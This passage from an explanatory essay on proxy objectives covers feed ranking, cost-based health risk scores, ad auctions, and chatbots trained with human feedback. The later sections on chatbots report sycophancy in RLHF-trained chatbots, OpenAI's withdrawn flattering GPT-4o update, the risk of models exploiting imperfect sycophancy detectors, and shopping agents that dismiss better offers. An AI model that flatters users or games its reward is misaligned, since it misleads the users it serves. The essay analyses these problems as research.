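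These problems can arise without a profit motive. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plugin built purely to help the user would cause them too if it re-ranked a feed by the user's past activity. Their model assumes that users correctly forecast what a visit will be worth to them, and that past use does not change how much they enjoy later use. Real users who misjudge their visits may keep returning to a feed they regret using, in which case the platform would not even have a fall in visits to warn it.

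### Hurried choices in the laboratory

The impulsive side may also care about different things, such as who recommended a film. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) start from psychological research in which people favour others like themselves more in snap decisions than in slow ones. In their model, the chance of a click rises with u, the value of a post to the user. If the post comes from someone in another group, u is reduced to u(1 − b), where b is larger when the user reacts quickly. An algorithm trained on hurried clicks should therefore favour the user's own group more than one trained on slower clicks.

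The researchers tested this with 981 people recruited through Prolific (992 in the paper's tables). Participants chose four films from a list of 42, seen three at a time, and received a link to watch one of their choices. Each film came with a real review under a made-up name that signalled race and gender. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, a name carried no information about the film. They gave about half the participants five minutes, warned them that this was not much time and showed them a clock that counted milliseconds. They gave the rest fifteen minutes and told them that this was plenty.

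Agan and colleagues report that unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if its recommender shared their race or gender, against a base rate of about 18%. Hurried participants were 3.1 points more likely to do so. (The paper's regression table implies 0.9 and 3.0.) The researchers then trained one algorithm on each set of choices and had both rank films for the same group of held-out users. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked films whose recommenders shared the user's race or gender 2.7 places above the others, and the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about 1 place above.

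A second experiment, with 753 white men, supported the theory less well. The own-group gap was 0.8 points when the men were not rushed and 0.5 points when they were, and neither figure was statistically significant. Yet the algorithms trained on these choices favoured the men's own group, by 1.9 places when trained on the unrushed choices and 3.3 places when trained on the rushed ones.

Sorting can magnify a small difference. Suppose people click on films from own-group recommenders 13% of the time and on otherwise identical films from other recommenders 12% of the time. In a few hundred choices, chance would hide that difference. But an algorithm that sorts films by predicted clicks would put every film in the first set above every film in the second. It would do so for all users with similar characteristics, including those who never cared about the name. This explains how the rankings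 could show a clear tilt when the choices did not. It doesn't explain as well why the hurried choices produced the more biased algorithm, because in this experiment they were no more biased than the others. Each condition produced only one algorithm, so chance patterns in the training data may have played a part.

A third experiment tested how such a ranking affects the next user. Another 757 white men chose films in a hurry, some from a randomly ordered list and the rest from a list ordered by the algorithm trained on the second experiment's hurried choices. The own-group gap was under one point and not statistically significant with the random order, but rose to about four points with the algorithm's order. Agan and colleagues call this a double penalty because the algorithm makes people less likely to see out-group recommendations, and people are then less likely to choose them.

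Five minutes may not have rushed participants much. In the first experiment, hurried participants took 3.8 minutes on average and unhurried ones took 5.7. The team did not know how fast people have to go before they choose automatically, so Agan (2025), in a trial registration also titled *Automating Automaticity*, set out a larger version with two groups of 1,600 white men, one with a five-minute rush and the other with a one-minute rush. The design can detect an effect of 2.1 points, the same as the extra own-group gap that rushing produced in the first experiment, according to the paper's regression.

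### News Feed and People You May Know

Agan and colleagues also audited Facebook's News Feed, which ranks posts, and People You May Know, which ranks suggested friends. Users react to many posts in passing, while adding a friend is a rarer and weightier decision. In a survey of 300 people, respondents reported deliberating more over adding a suggested friend than over reacting to a post, by 0.22 standard deviations on a combined index.

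For the US audit, 662 Facebook users shared their screens with an interviewer over Zoom between March and October 2020. They went through the first 60 posts in their feed and rated each one written by a person from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). The interviewer noted each author's apparent race. If News Feed matched users' stated preferences, posts with the same rating should have appeared at about the same position, whoever wrote them.

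Among posts that users rated equally, those by people of the user's own race ranked 1.19 places higher, with a standard error of 0.21. A post that the user wanted to see one standard deviation more ranked 1.69 places higher, so a shared race counted for about 70% as much. The users' own ratings showed no significant preference for either group. Family ties did not explain the gap, which was about the same size for posts from people outside the family. As a result, users see some posts they want less in place of posts they want more, and friends whose posts rank lower lose some of their audience.

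Of these users, 436 also went through their first 60 friend suggestions. Own-group suggestions ranked 0.24 places lower, with a standard error of 0.22, so the audit detected no bias. In this sample, which was mostly young and female and about 40% Asian, the audit could rule out an own-group advantage of more than about 0.19 places. After the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the US population, the estimate became 0.35 places with a standard error of 0.45, which is too imprecise to exclude a bias as large as News Feed's.

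In India, the team defined groups by religion, Hindu or Muslim, and recruited about 200 users, of whom 183 appear in the results. Among posts with equal ratings, those from the user's own group ranked 1.11 places higher in News Feed (standard error 0.40). In friend suggestions, the own-group advantage was 0.15 places. This was not statistically significant, but the data do not rule out an advantage as large as 0.84 places.

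The contrast between the two rankings fits the theory, though Agan and colleagues acknowledge that it does not isolate quick reactions as the cause. The rankings differ in many other ways, and outsiders can't inspect either algorithm. Users also answered different questions about posts and suggested friends. They said how much they wanted to see each post, but only how familiar each suggested friend was. A ranking that matches familiarity may not match whom the user would like to befriend.

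This difference also weakens one of Agan and colleagues' replies to the worry that people hid a preference for their own group when they rated posts. They argue that the same reticence should have distorted the friend ratings, where they found no bias. But people have less reason to hide whether they recognise someone. The other reply is stronger. Participants did not know that the study was about race, and none of the 50 whom interviewers asked to guess its purpose mentioned race. To hide a preference, a participant would have had to keep a running count over dozens of posts.

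### Did Twitter's users want what they got?

Twitter users could switch between the engagement-based timeline and a chronological one, which showed the latest tweets from accounts they followed. Milli and colleagues compared the two for 806 US users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the engagement algorithm's first ten tweets through a browser extension and retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users rated all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also judged its leaning and its hostility towards the other side.

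The team registered its hypotheses in advance and measured each difference in standard deviations of the chronological timeline. The engagement timeline contained more anger (0.47), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). In political tweets, the increase in anger was 0.75. After reading the tweets the algorithm picked, users felt worse about their opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (0.08). They also reported more of all four emotions in the survey (happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety), although the researchers had expected the algorithm to leave them happier and less angry, since a company wants its users to come back.

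Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement timeline, which is consistent with their slight overall preference but not with their preference for political tweets. These results do not show that the algorithm served its users badly across the board.

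The chronological timeline shows what users would get without the algorithm, which may be far from the best available selection. To get closer to the best selection, Milli and colleagues took the roughly twenty tweets that each user had rated and kept the ten the user most wanted. They scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and broke ties at random. The tweets in this stated-preference timeline were happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in the engagement timeline.

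The feed ranked by stated preference was also more one-sided. Nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents, and nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. By contrast, Agan and colleagues had argued that ranking by stated preference would reduce the tilt towards one's own group in race and religion. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their political side deliberately as well as by reflex. If so, a feed that gives users what they say they want will sometimes be more one-sided. By the definition used here, that is not a bias against the user, even if it harms public debate.

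The researchers also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side. Ties are frequent with only three possible scores, so the rule greatly reduced hostile content. It also avoided the extra exposure to the user's own side. Since the rule only chose between tweets that a user had scored equally, it did not lower the scores of the tweets shown.

The re-ranking was an exploratory simulation, however, and nobody scrolled through the resulting timeline. It drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from political opponents to choose from. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit also did not measure lasting effects. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which changing people's feeds had no significant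 effect on their political hostility over periods of up to three months. To test ranking by stated preference properly, researchers would need to have people use such a feed for weeks and then ask them whether they were glad of it.

### Are considered answers any truer?

The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago uses a breakfast buffet to explain the idea behind the Facebook study. Someone grabs the doughnut but would choose the banana after some thought. On this account, the banana is what the person really prefers. A sceptic could reply that the person wants the doughnut and merely thinks they ought to want the banana. On that view, surveys record how people like to see themselves, and a platform that trusts surveys over clicks is paternalistic.

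Agan and colleagues concede that nobody can know a person's "true" preferences for certain, and say they apply the word to slow decisions for convenience. Kleinberg and colleagues adopt the reflective side's view as a premise, and their result depends on it. In the numerical case above, greater moreishness added four items to the session and left the user worse off by 4. If the momentary pleasure of each extra item counted for 0.5, the loss would be 2, and if it counted for 1, there would be no loss. Nothing in the model determines how much that pleasure should count.

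Neither paper recommends ignoring clicks, and Milli and colleagues want a balance between engagement and stated preference. How paternalistic it is to adjust a feed toward stated preferences depends partly on whose answers the platform uses. Users have little reason to object if a feed shows fewer of the posts they asked not to see. But few users fill in surveys, so Agan and colleagues propose to learn from those who do. The platform would compare their stated preferences with their clicks, predict the difference for each combination of user and content, and add that prediction to everyone's scores. If most people click on celebrity gossip more than they want to, gossip moves down the feed. Someone who clicks on gossip because they love it, but who never answered a survey, then sees less of it because of other people's answers.

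Their other proposal does not need stated preferences. Platforms record several kinds of behaviour, some more automatic than others. Suppose users favour their own group by 6 points in what they linger on and by 4 points in what they comment on, and a survey rates the automaticity of lingering at 3 and of commenting at 1. A straight line through these two results reaches 3 points at zero automaticity, so the platform would treat 3 points of the favouritism as deliberate preference and remove the rest. This assumes that the relationship is a straight line and that a more deliberate act is a better sign of what someone wants. The second assumption is doubtful for comments, because people write considered replies to posts that infuriate them.

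The survey answers may not be carefully considered either. In the Facebook audit, many participants rated up to 60 posts and 60 suggested friends in a session of about an hour, which leaves about half a minute for each. The Twitter users answered a series of questions about some twenty tweets, and Milli and colleagues could not rule out fatigue. These ratings take more thought than a reaction made while scrolling, but less than a judgment made after reflection. The answer could also depend on when the platform asks. A reader might choose to skip a long report on a famine if asked beforehand, feel miserable just after reading it, and be glad a month later to have known. None of the three papers says which of those answers a feed should follow.

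## How can a well-meant objective favour the wrong option?

Engagement is one example of a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the principal cares about. Hospitals, advertisers and chatbot developers also rely on proxies, because no database records medical need or good advice directly. But a proxy usually leaves something out, and an algorithm that maximises it will choose an option that scores slightly higher on the proxy, however much worse that option is in the respects the proxy omits.

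### When the objective leaves something out

Suppose a principal cares about two things, x and y, which must share 100 units of a resource. A split is worth √x + √y to the principal, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The best split is even, worth √50 + √50 ≈ 14.1. An agent rewarded only for x will choose x = 100 and y = 0, which is worth 10 to the principal.

The agent looks useful for much of the way. If it starts at x = 10, where the value is 12.6, its first 40 units of progress raise the value to 14.1, so someone who checked early on would have told it to continue. By x = 90 the value is back at 12.6, and the last ten units reduce it to 10.

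The loss in this example is limited because y can't fall below zero, but some quantities can, such as savings when a person borrows. Let x be the dollars an agent spends on purchases for its user and y the user's savings, with x + y = 100 as before, and let the value to the user be 10√x + y. This value is highest, at 125, with $25 of purchases and $75 of savings. If the agent is rewarded only for purchases and can borrow in the user's name, it will spend more than $100. With $400 of purchases and a $300 debt, the value is −100, and it keeps falling as the agent borrows more.

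Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* when this unlimited loss occurs. In their model, the principal cares about several attributes of the world, always prefers more of each, and faces a limit on what is feasible. The agent's reward is an incomplete proxy, meaning that it depends on only some of these attributes, and the agent keeps increasing it until it can get no higher. If the feasible states worth at least u to the principal form a closed and bounded set for every value u, however low, then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually leaves the principal with u or less for any choice of u, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, there is at least one incomplete proxy that an agent can optimise forever without this happening.

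The condition means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are one reason it might hold. The thousandth dollar of purchases gives the user less than the first, but takes just as much out of savings.

The theorem describes what happens in the limit, and real systems stop well short of it, so it cannot be used to estimate how much harm a particular system does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work through a recommender whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value rose at first but ended below its starting level, whichever two of these they put in the reward.

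### Predicting cost to find the sickest patients

A proxy can also be more accurate for some people than for others. Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are scarce, so software scores the patients, who are the people affected. The principal is the health system, which wants to find the patients with the greatest need.

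*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used product. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but no information on race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the next. Cost was the label, the recorded outcome that a learning system learns to predict. The health system that supplied the data automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

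The researchers had scores and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

Yet the software did what its developers had trained it to do, which was to predict cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, so they had to be sicker to reach the same score. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles, such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust and discrimination within medical care. Better predictions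 of cost would not have removed the bias, because Black patients' actual costs were lower than those of equally sick White patients.

To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models that were identical except that one predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergencies and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic illnesses that flared up that year. Among patients kept out of the training data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the total-cost model's highest-risk group and 26.7% of the illness model's. The illness model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

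The paper also reports a larger rise, from 17.7% to 46.5%, in the share of Black patients among those put forward automatically. This result comes from a simulation rather than a new label. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. The simulation estimates the size of the disparity, but none of the three retrained models came close to 46.5%.

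Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, so they could have corrected the scores, but their choices made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each score level would have given 18.3%, which is not significantly different, while picking those with the most predicted illnesses within each level would have given 26.9%.

How much the health system lost depends on its goal. If the goal was to help the sickest patients, it gave many places to the wrong people. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that such programmes also aim to save money, which makes cost a more reasonable label. But total cost is still a doubtful choice, because the programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, so they may save little on a patient whose expensive treatment is entirely predictable.

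Becker's Hospital Review reported that the software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found 48,772 more chronic conditions among Black patients. Later research has treated the case as a standard example of label bias. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits it to study which inputs a score should use. When the label is wrong, extra information does not always improve the score. Suppose that patients who live far from a clinic visit it less and therefore cost less. Adding distance to the inputs would make the cost predictions more accurate, but it would also lower the scores of distant patients who are just as ill as those nearby.

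*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a label, because cost is well measured and predicts the use of care. That is true of a check on the whole population, but comparing illness between groups with equal scores, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, is also a fairly ordinary test, and it can require quite little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used a method that needed only 1,024 patients to compare the same three candidate labels.

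### Showing a job advertisement to the cheapest audience

In the hospital case, somebody chose the wrong thing to predict. An objective can also go wrong because of what other people are willing to pay. In 2016, a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and maths (STEM) advertised on Facebook in 191 countries. The website, which was the principal, wanted to reach men and women alike. It set the audience to all adults and left Facebook's algorithm to decide who saw the advertisement. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), who ran the campaign as a test with the website, report in *Algorithmic Bias?* that the advertisement reached over 20% more men than women.

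The website first offered at most 20 cents per click in each country, then raised the limit to as much as 60 cents in 29 countries where the advertisement had reached too few people. Men received about 2.5 million impressions (displays of the advertisement) and women about 2.0 million. The gap was wider among people aged 35 to 44, with men receiving 45% more impressions than women.

Women who saw the advertisement clicked on it more often than men did, 0.167% of the time against 0.131%, so Lambrecht and Tucker rejected the explanation that the algorithm had learned to show it to women less often because they were less interested. They also rejected the idea that there were too few women to reach, since women made up 54% of Facebook's American users and were more active than men.

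The algorithm might instead have learned local prejudice about women's work. To test this, the researchers compared countries on female employment, girls' schooling, a World Bank index of gender equality and national income. None of these measures significantly predicted the gap in the number of people reached. This evidence is weaker, though, because the equality index covered only 42 countries and the researchers treated countries with missing data as not above the median. When they counted impressions instead of people, two measures became significant, but in opposite directions. The gap was larger where more women worked and smaller where more girls attended secondary school.

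Lambrecht and Tucker think the most likely explanation is that advertisements cost more to show to women. Facebook auctions each opportunity to show an advertisement, and shops bid high to reach women because women control much household spending. Suppose the website bids 20 cents for everyone and wins the auction for 60 of every 100 men who come online but only 50 of every 100 women. Its advertisement then reaches 20% more men than women, even though the bids are equal and no part of the algorithm refers to gender.

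Facebook's suggested bids support this account. They averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men, rising to around 10 cents higher for women aged 25 to 44. The clicks the website bought cost 12 cents for both sexes, as one would expect if it lost the more expensive auctions. In separate data from an online retailer, women who clicked on an advertisement were more likely than men to put something in their basket, which could explain why shops bid more for them.

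In smaller tests in the United States, men also saw the advertisement more often than women, by 38,000 impressions to 26,817 on Google's display network, 66,243 to 52,363 on Twitter, and 9,595 to 1,560 on Instagram. The price explanation fits some of these results better than others. On Instagram, men clicked more often, so the algorithm may have been following clicks as well as prices. On Twitter, the campaign's spending averaged 71 cents per thousand impressions for men and 59 cents for women, though Twitter charged for engagement rather than impressions. Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on price suggestive because they could not see inside the auction.

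Separate campaigns for men and women could have balanced delivery between them, but Facebook rejected the advertisements when the researchers tried this. Its anti-discrimination policy, based on American employment law, does not allow job-related advertisements to exclude one sex. Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that platforms could offer advertisers an option to balance delivery between groups.

The website lost something because it cared who saw the advertisement as well as how cheap the clicks were, and it had no way to express that in its bid. If it had wanted only cheap clicks, it would have had nothing to complain about. Facebook was not acting for the women who did not see the advertisement in this transaction, and they could hardly complain about an advertisement they did not know existed.

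### How a small preference among raters becomes a habit

A chatbot's principal is the user, who wants a good answer. Developers can't check millions of answers, so they pay raters to compare pairs of them. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers in line with the raters' choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust the chatbot to give high-scoring answers more often.

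The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the chance p that a rater prefers A depends on the difference:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Rearranging gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose answer A flatters the user, answer B is frank, and raters prefer A in 55% of pairs. The difference in reward is ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20. If the chatbot only matched this slight preference, users would get the flattering answer 55% of the time.

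But the developer trains the chatbot to earn as much reward as possible, subject to a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. A setting β determines the strength of the penalty. With ideal training, each answer's new probability is

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose β = 0.1 and the chatbot is equally likely to give either answer before training. Training gives the flattering answer a relative weight of exp(0.20 / 0.1) ≈ 7.4 and the frank one a weight of 1. The chatbot then flatters in 7.4 / 8.4 ≈ 88% of cases, although raters preferred the flattering answer in only 55%.

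The starting point matters too. If the original model flattered only one time in twenty, the same training would raise the rate to 28%.

A developer can also skip this training, have the chatbot write several answers and show only the one with the highest score. If every flattering answer scores even slightly above every frank one, the user sees a flattering answer whenever there is at least one among the candidates. With four candidates, each equally likely to be flattering or frank, this happens 94% of the time, however small the raters' preference for flattery.

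In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give the general condition under which training increases sycophancy, their term for agreeing with a user's false belief. They prove that this happens exactly when, among the original model's answers, agreement is positively correlated with the exponential weight used above. (Their β multiplies the reward instead of dividing it.) If training changes the model only slightly, the condition is that agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

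The average is taken over differences in reward, so a strong preference in a few comparisons can outweigh a weak one in many. If raters choose agreement 55% of the time in nine pairs of answers but choose the correction 95% of the time in a tenth, the average difference is

(9 × 0.20 − 2.94) / 10 ≈ −0.11

and gentle training makes the model less sycophantic. More aggressive training could still have the opposite effect if a few agreeing answers have exceptionally high rewards, because the exponential gives those the most weight.

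Shapira and colleagues also measured how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, either as a tentative suggestion or as a challenge to the model's first answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward for roughly 30–40% of the questions. As the number of candidate answers grew, choosing the highest-scoring one made the chatbot more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

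Reward models therefore favoured the correction in most cases, and a developer who trained against them would fix some errors while making others worse. The 30–40% figure does not measure how often a chatbot misleads people in practice, because every question contained a planted mistake and the researchers told the model which side to take. They also found that a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before, but they compared only two versions.

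*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found in existing preference data that raters were more likely to favour answers that matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. Agreement may seem kinder, even to a rater who knows better, or the rater may share the user's misconception. In the second case, the problem should be worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. They leave this as a conjecture, but it is important for commercial chatbots, where the people who press the thumbs-up button are rating replies to their own questions.

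### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

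The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A small shift in weights can have a large effect. Suppose the primary signal favours the frank answer by 0.3, the thumbs signal favours the flattering one by 0.5, and the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the frank answer leads by 0.14, and with β = 0.1 the chatbot flatters 20% of the time. At 40% of the weight, the flattering answer leads by 0.02 and the chatbot flatters 55% of the time.

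These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not publish the real ones. The company called its explanation an early assessment, said each of the changes had looked beneficial on its own, and did not report a test that removed only the thumbs signal. The evidence therefore does not show that this signal caused the whole problem.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The company's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions. People who enjoy flattery will also say that they like a flattering model, so those reactions had much the same flaw as the reward and could not reveal it.

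OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an announcement quoted by the developer Simon Willison, that it had “focused too much on short-term feedback” and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company also said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that a single default personality could not suit all of them.

### Does flattery change what users do?

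A flattering answer to a factual question deprives the user of a correct belief. The harm from flattering advice about a quarrel is harder to identify, because the user may have wanted comfort. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes an experiment on this kind of advice. Participants chose a scenario similar to something they had been through, described their side and discussed it with an AI model over eight exchanges. The researchers told one version of the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and compared it with a non-sycophantic version.

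In the paper's experiment, sycophancy made people less inclined to act for the benefit of others and more dependent on the AI. The participants discussed their own conflicts, which makes the experiment more realistic than one with invented stories. But it measured only intentions, and someone who leaves a chat determined not to apologise may apologise the next day. The sycophantic model was also explicitly told to take the user's side, so the experiment shows what pronounced flattery can do, but not how much the milder tendency left by ordinary training affects people.

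The other person in the quarrel may also be worse off, but that person is not the chatbot's principal. The user is worse off if, on reflection, they would have preferred to hear the other side. A thumbs-up at the end of the conversation comes too early to show whether they would have.

### Does a better proxy solve the problem?

Replacing cost with illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. But a count of recorded illnesses is also only a proxy for need. A doctor has to diagnose an illness before it appears in the records, so patients who see doctors less often may have fewer recorded illnesses as well as lower costs. If so, the new label still understates their need. It also doesn't measure who would benefit most from the programme. A person with three well-controlled illnesses might gain less from a dedicated nurse than a person with one neglected illness.

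For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic than it was originally. In the example with the 55% preference, that penalty is 0.20, which exactly cancels the raters' preference and reduces the share of flattering answers from 88% to 50%, which is still high but no worse than before training.

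The penalty also needs a detector that can recognise agreement, and the developer has to know which beliefs are false, because a penalty on all agreement would teach the chatbot to contradict users who are right. Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement is often implicit or takes the form of selective framing, and that training against an imperfect detector risks teaching the chatbot to exploit its errors. A chatbot might stop saying “you're right” but leave out the facts that show the user is wrong, in which case the detector would be the proxy that fails. Shapira and colleagues report that others have reduced sycophancy with such penalties, but did not test their own minimal version.

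Another option is to optimise less, which *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists among the proposed responses to misspecified objectives. In the formula above, this means a larger β. But training also reinforces good preferences, and optimising less weakens that effect too. The table compares the flattering answer, which 55% of raters prefer, with a correct answer to a maths question, which we suppose 80% of raters prefer to a wrong one. Both start at 50%.

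| β | Flattering answer | Correct maths answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 88% | over 99.99% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts flattery by 15 points and barely reduces maths accuracy. Raising it to 1 cuts flattery by another 18 points but makes one maths answer in five wrong. Gentler training therefore helps most when raters' preferences for good answers are strong and their preferences for bad ones are slight. It can't help where raters strongly prefer a bad answer, as they might if nearly all of them shared a misconception.

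Developers could also replace human raters with written rules or other models, and Shapira and colleagues think their results support this. It would remove the human wish to be agreeable. But Parikh's work on brand recommendations suggests that a model that judges answers can pass on its own preferences, which nobody may have thought to look for.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell are more hopeful about proxies that people keep changing. In their method, the principal rewards whichever attributes currently add the most value per unit of resource, lets the agent work for a short time, and then chooses again. In the square-root example, the principal would reward x while it was below 50 and then stop the agent. If the principal checks often enough and the agent wastes nothing, every step is an improvement. To be sure of reaching the best possible outcome, the principal must instead reward two attributes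 each time, the one that currently adds the most value per unit and the one that adds the least. The agent then shifts resources from one to the other, and it must be able to hold all other attributes constant. Without any such assumptions, the only safe course in their model is to switch the agent off at the start.

The main advantage of this procedure is that it doesn't require a complete description of what the principal wants. It is much easier to notice that savings are running low than to write down in advance what every dollar is worth. But the procedure works only if someone is watching for such problems. OpenAI's users could see the flattery on their screens, and the company reversed the update within days. At the hospital, a sick patient with a low score could not know that healthier people had scored higher. The diagnoses that revealed the gap were in the hospital's own records,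 but someone had to compare them with the scores, and there was little reason to do so because the cost predictions were accurate.

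## Do shopping agents choose by things their users do not care about?

Someone who sends an AI assistant to buy a stapler cares about its price, how well it works and perhaps its colour, but not whether it was listed in the top or bottom row of the results page. An agent that favours one row is weighing something of no value to the shopper, who is its principal. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to measure how much such things affect agents' choices.

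### The shop and the request

The shop, ACES (short for Agentic e-CommercE Simulator), sells eight kinds of goods, from toothpaste and toilet paper to washing machines. For each kind, the researchers took eight listings from Amazon. The results page shows them in two rows of four, each with its title, price, average rating and number of reviews. The agent, a model that can read images, gets a screenshot of the page and puts one product in the cart. It can't scroll, open a product page or read the reviews, so the test isolates the choice from many of the other ways a real shopping agent might fail.

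The standard request is deliberately vague. It tells the agent to buy a good product for someone who has stated no requirements, judge what would suit a typical person, and explain its reasoning before buying. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, starting in early August 2025. The team left out models that reason at length before answering, and switched that feature off where it was optional, because shoppers are unlikely to wait for slow agents. All three models now have successors.

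The three models bought different things when offered the same goods. Over 1,000 runs with shuffled positions, Claude chose a Fitbit Inspire in 45% of its fitness watch purchases, while the other two chose it in about 25%. None of the three bought a stapler from Amazon Basics or Arrow. Brand preferences learned from text may explain some of these choices. The shopper's request stated no preferences, so the results show at most that the models favoured some products, and nobody can say which model served the shopper better.

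### Tests with a right answer

A loss to the user is easier to prove when one option dominates the rest, meaning it is better in at least one respect and worse in none. Allouah and colleagues showed agents eight identical listings, except that one had a lower price or a rating 0.1 higher on the five-star scale. The table gives the share of runs in which each model bought one of the other seven. An agent that chose at random would do so 87.5% of the time.

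| Model | One item 1% cheaper | One item 10% cheaper | One rating 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every failure here is a delegation loss, because no shopper would pay more for the same thing. The amounts are mostly small. On a $20 product, GPT-4.1's failures cost the shopper an average of about 2 cents per purchase, whether the cheaper item is 1% or 10% cheaper. In the 10% case, Claude Sonnet 3.5 would have cost the shopper 65 cents per purchase, and Claude Sonnet 4 nothing. But newer models were not always better, since Claude Sonnet 4 overlooked the higher rating four times as often as Claude Sonnet 3.7 did.

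The researchers also read the explanations that the models gave when they failed. Some treated all eight listings as identical. Some identified the best one and bought another without giving a reason. Others dismissed the better offer, for instance as a display error or a temporary discount, or wrote that they had chosen the "standard" price. The first kind of failure looks like noise. A habit of choosing the most common price would be a bias, since it would work against whichever seller offered a discount. (A model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice, so the explanations are only a hint.)

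The agents handled explicit instructions better. Allouah and colleagues asked for products such as a fitness watch within a $25 budget, a pink stapler or a Colgate toothpaste, and only one product on each page qualified. Claude Sonnet 3.5 got the colour wrong in 13.5% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 3.8%. The GPT and Gemini models made no mistakes, and Claude Sonnet 4 made none on budgets or brands. The researchers describe a steady improvement across releases, but only the Claude models improved, since the others had made no errors to begin with.

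### How much each feature counts

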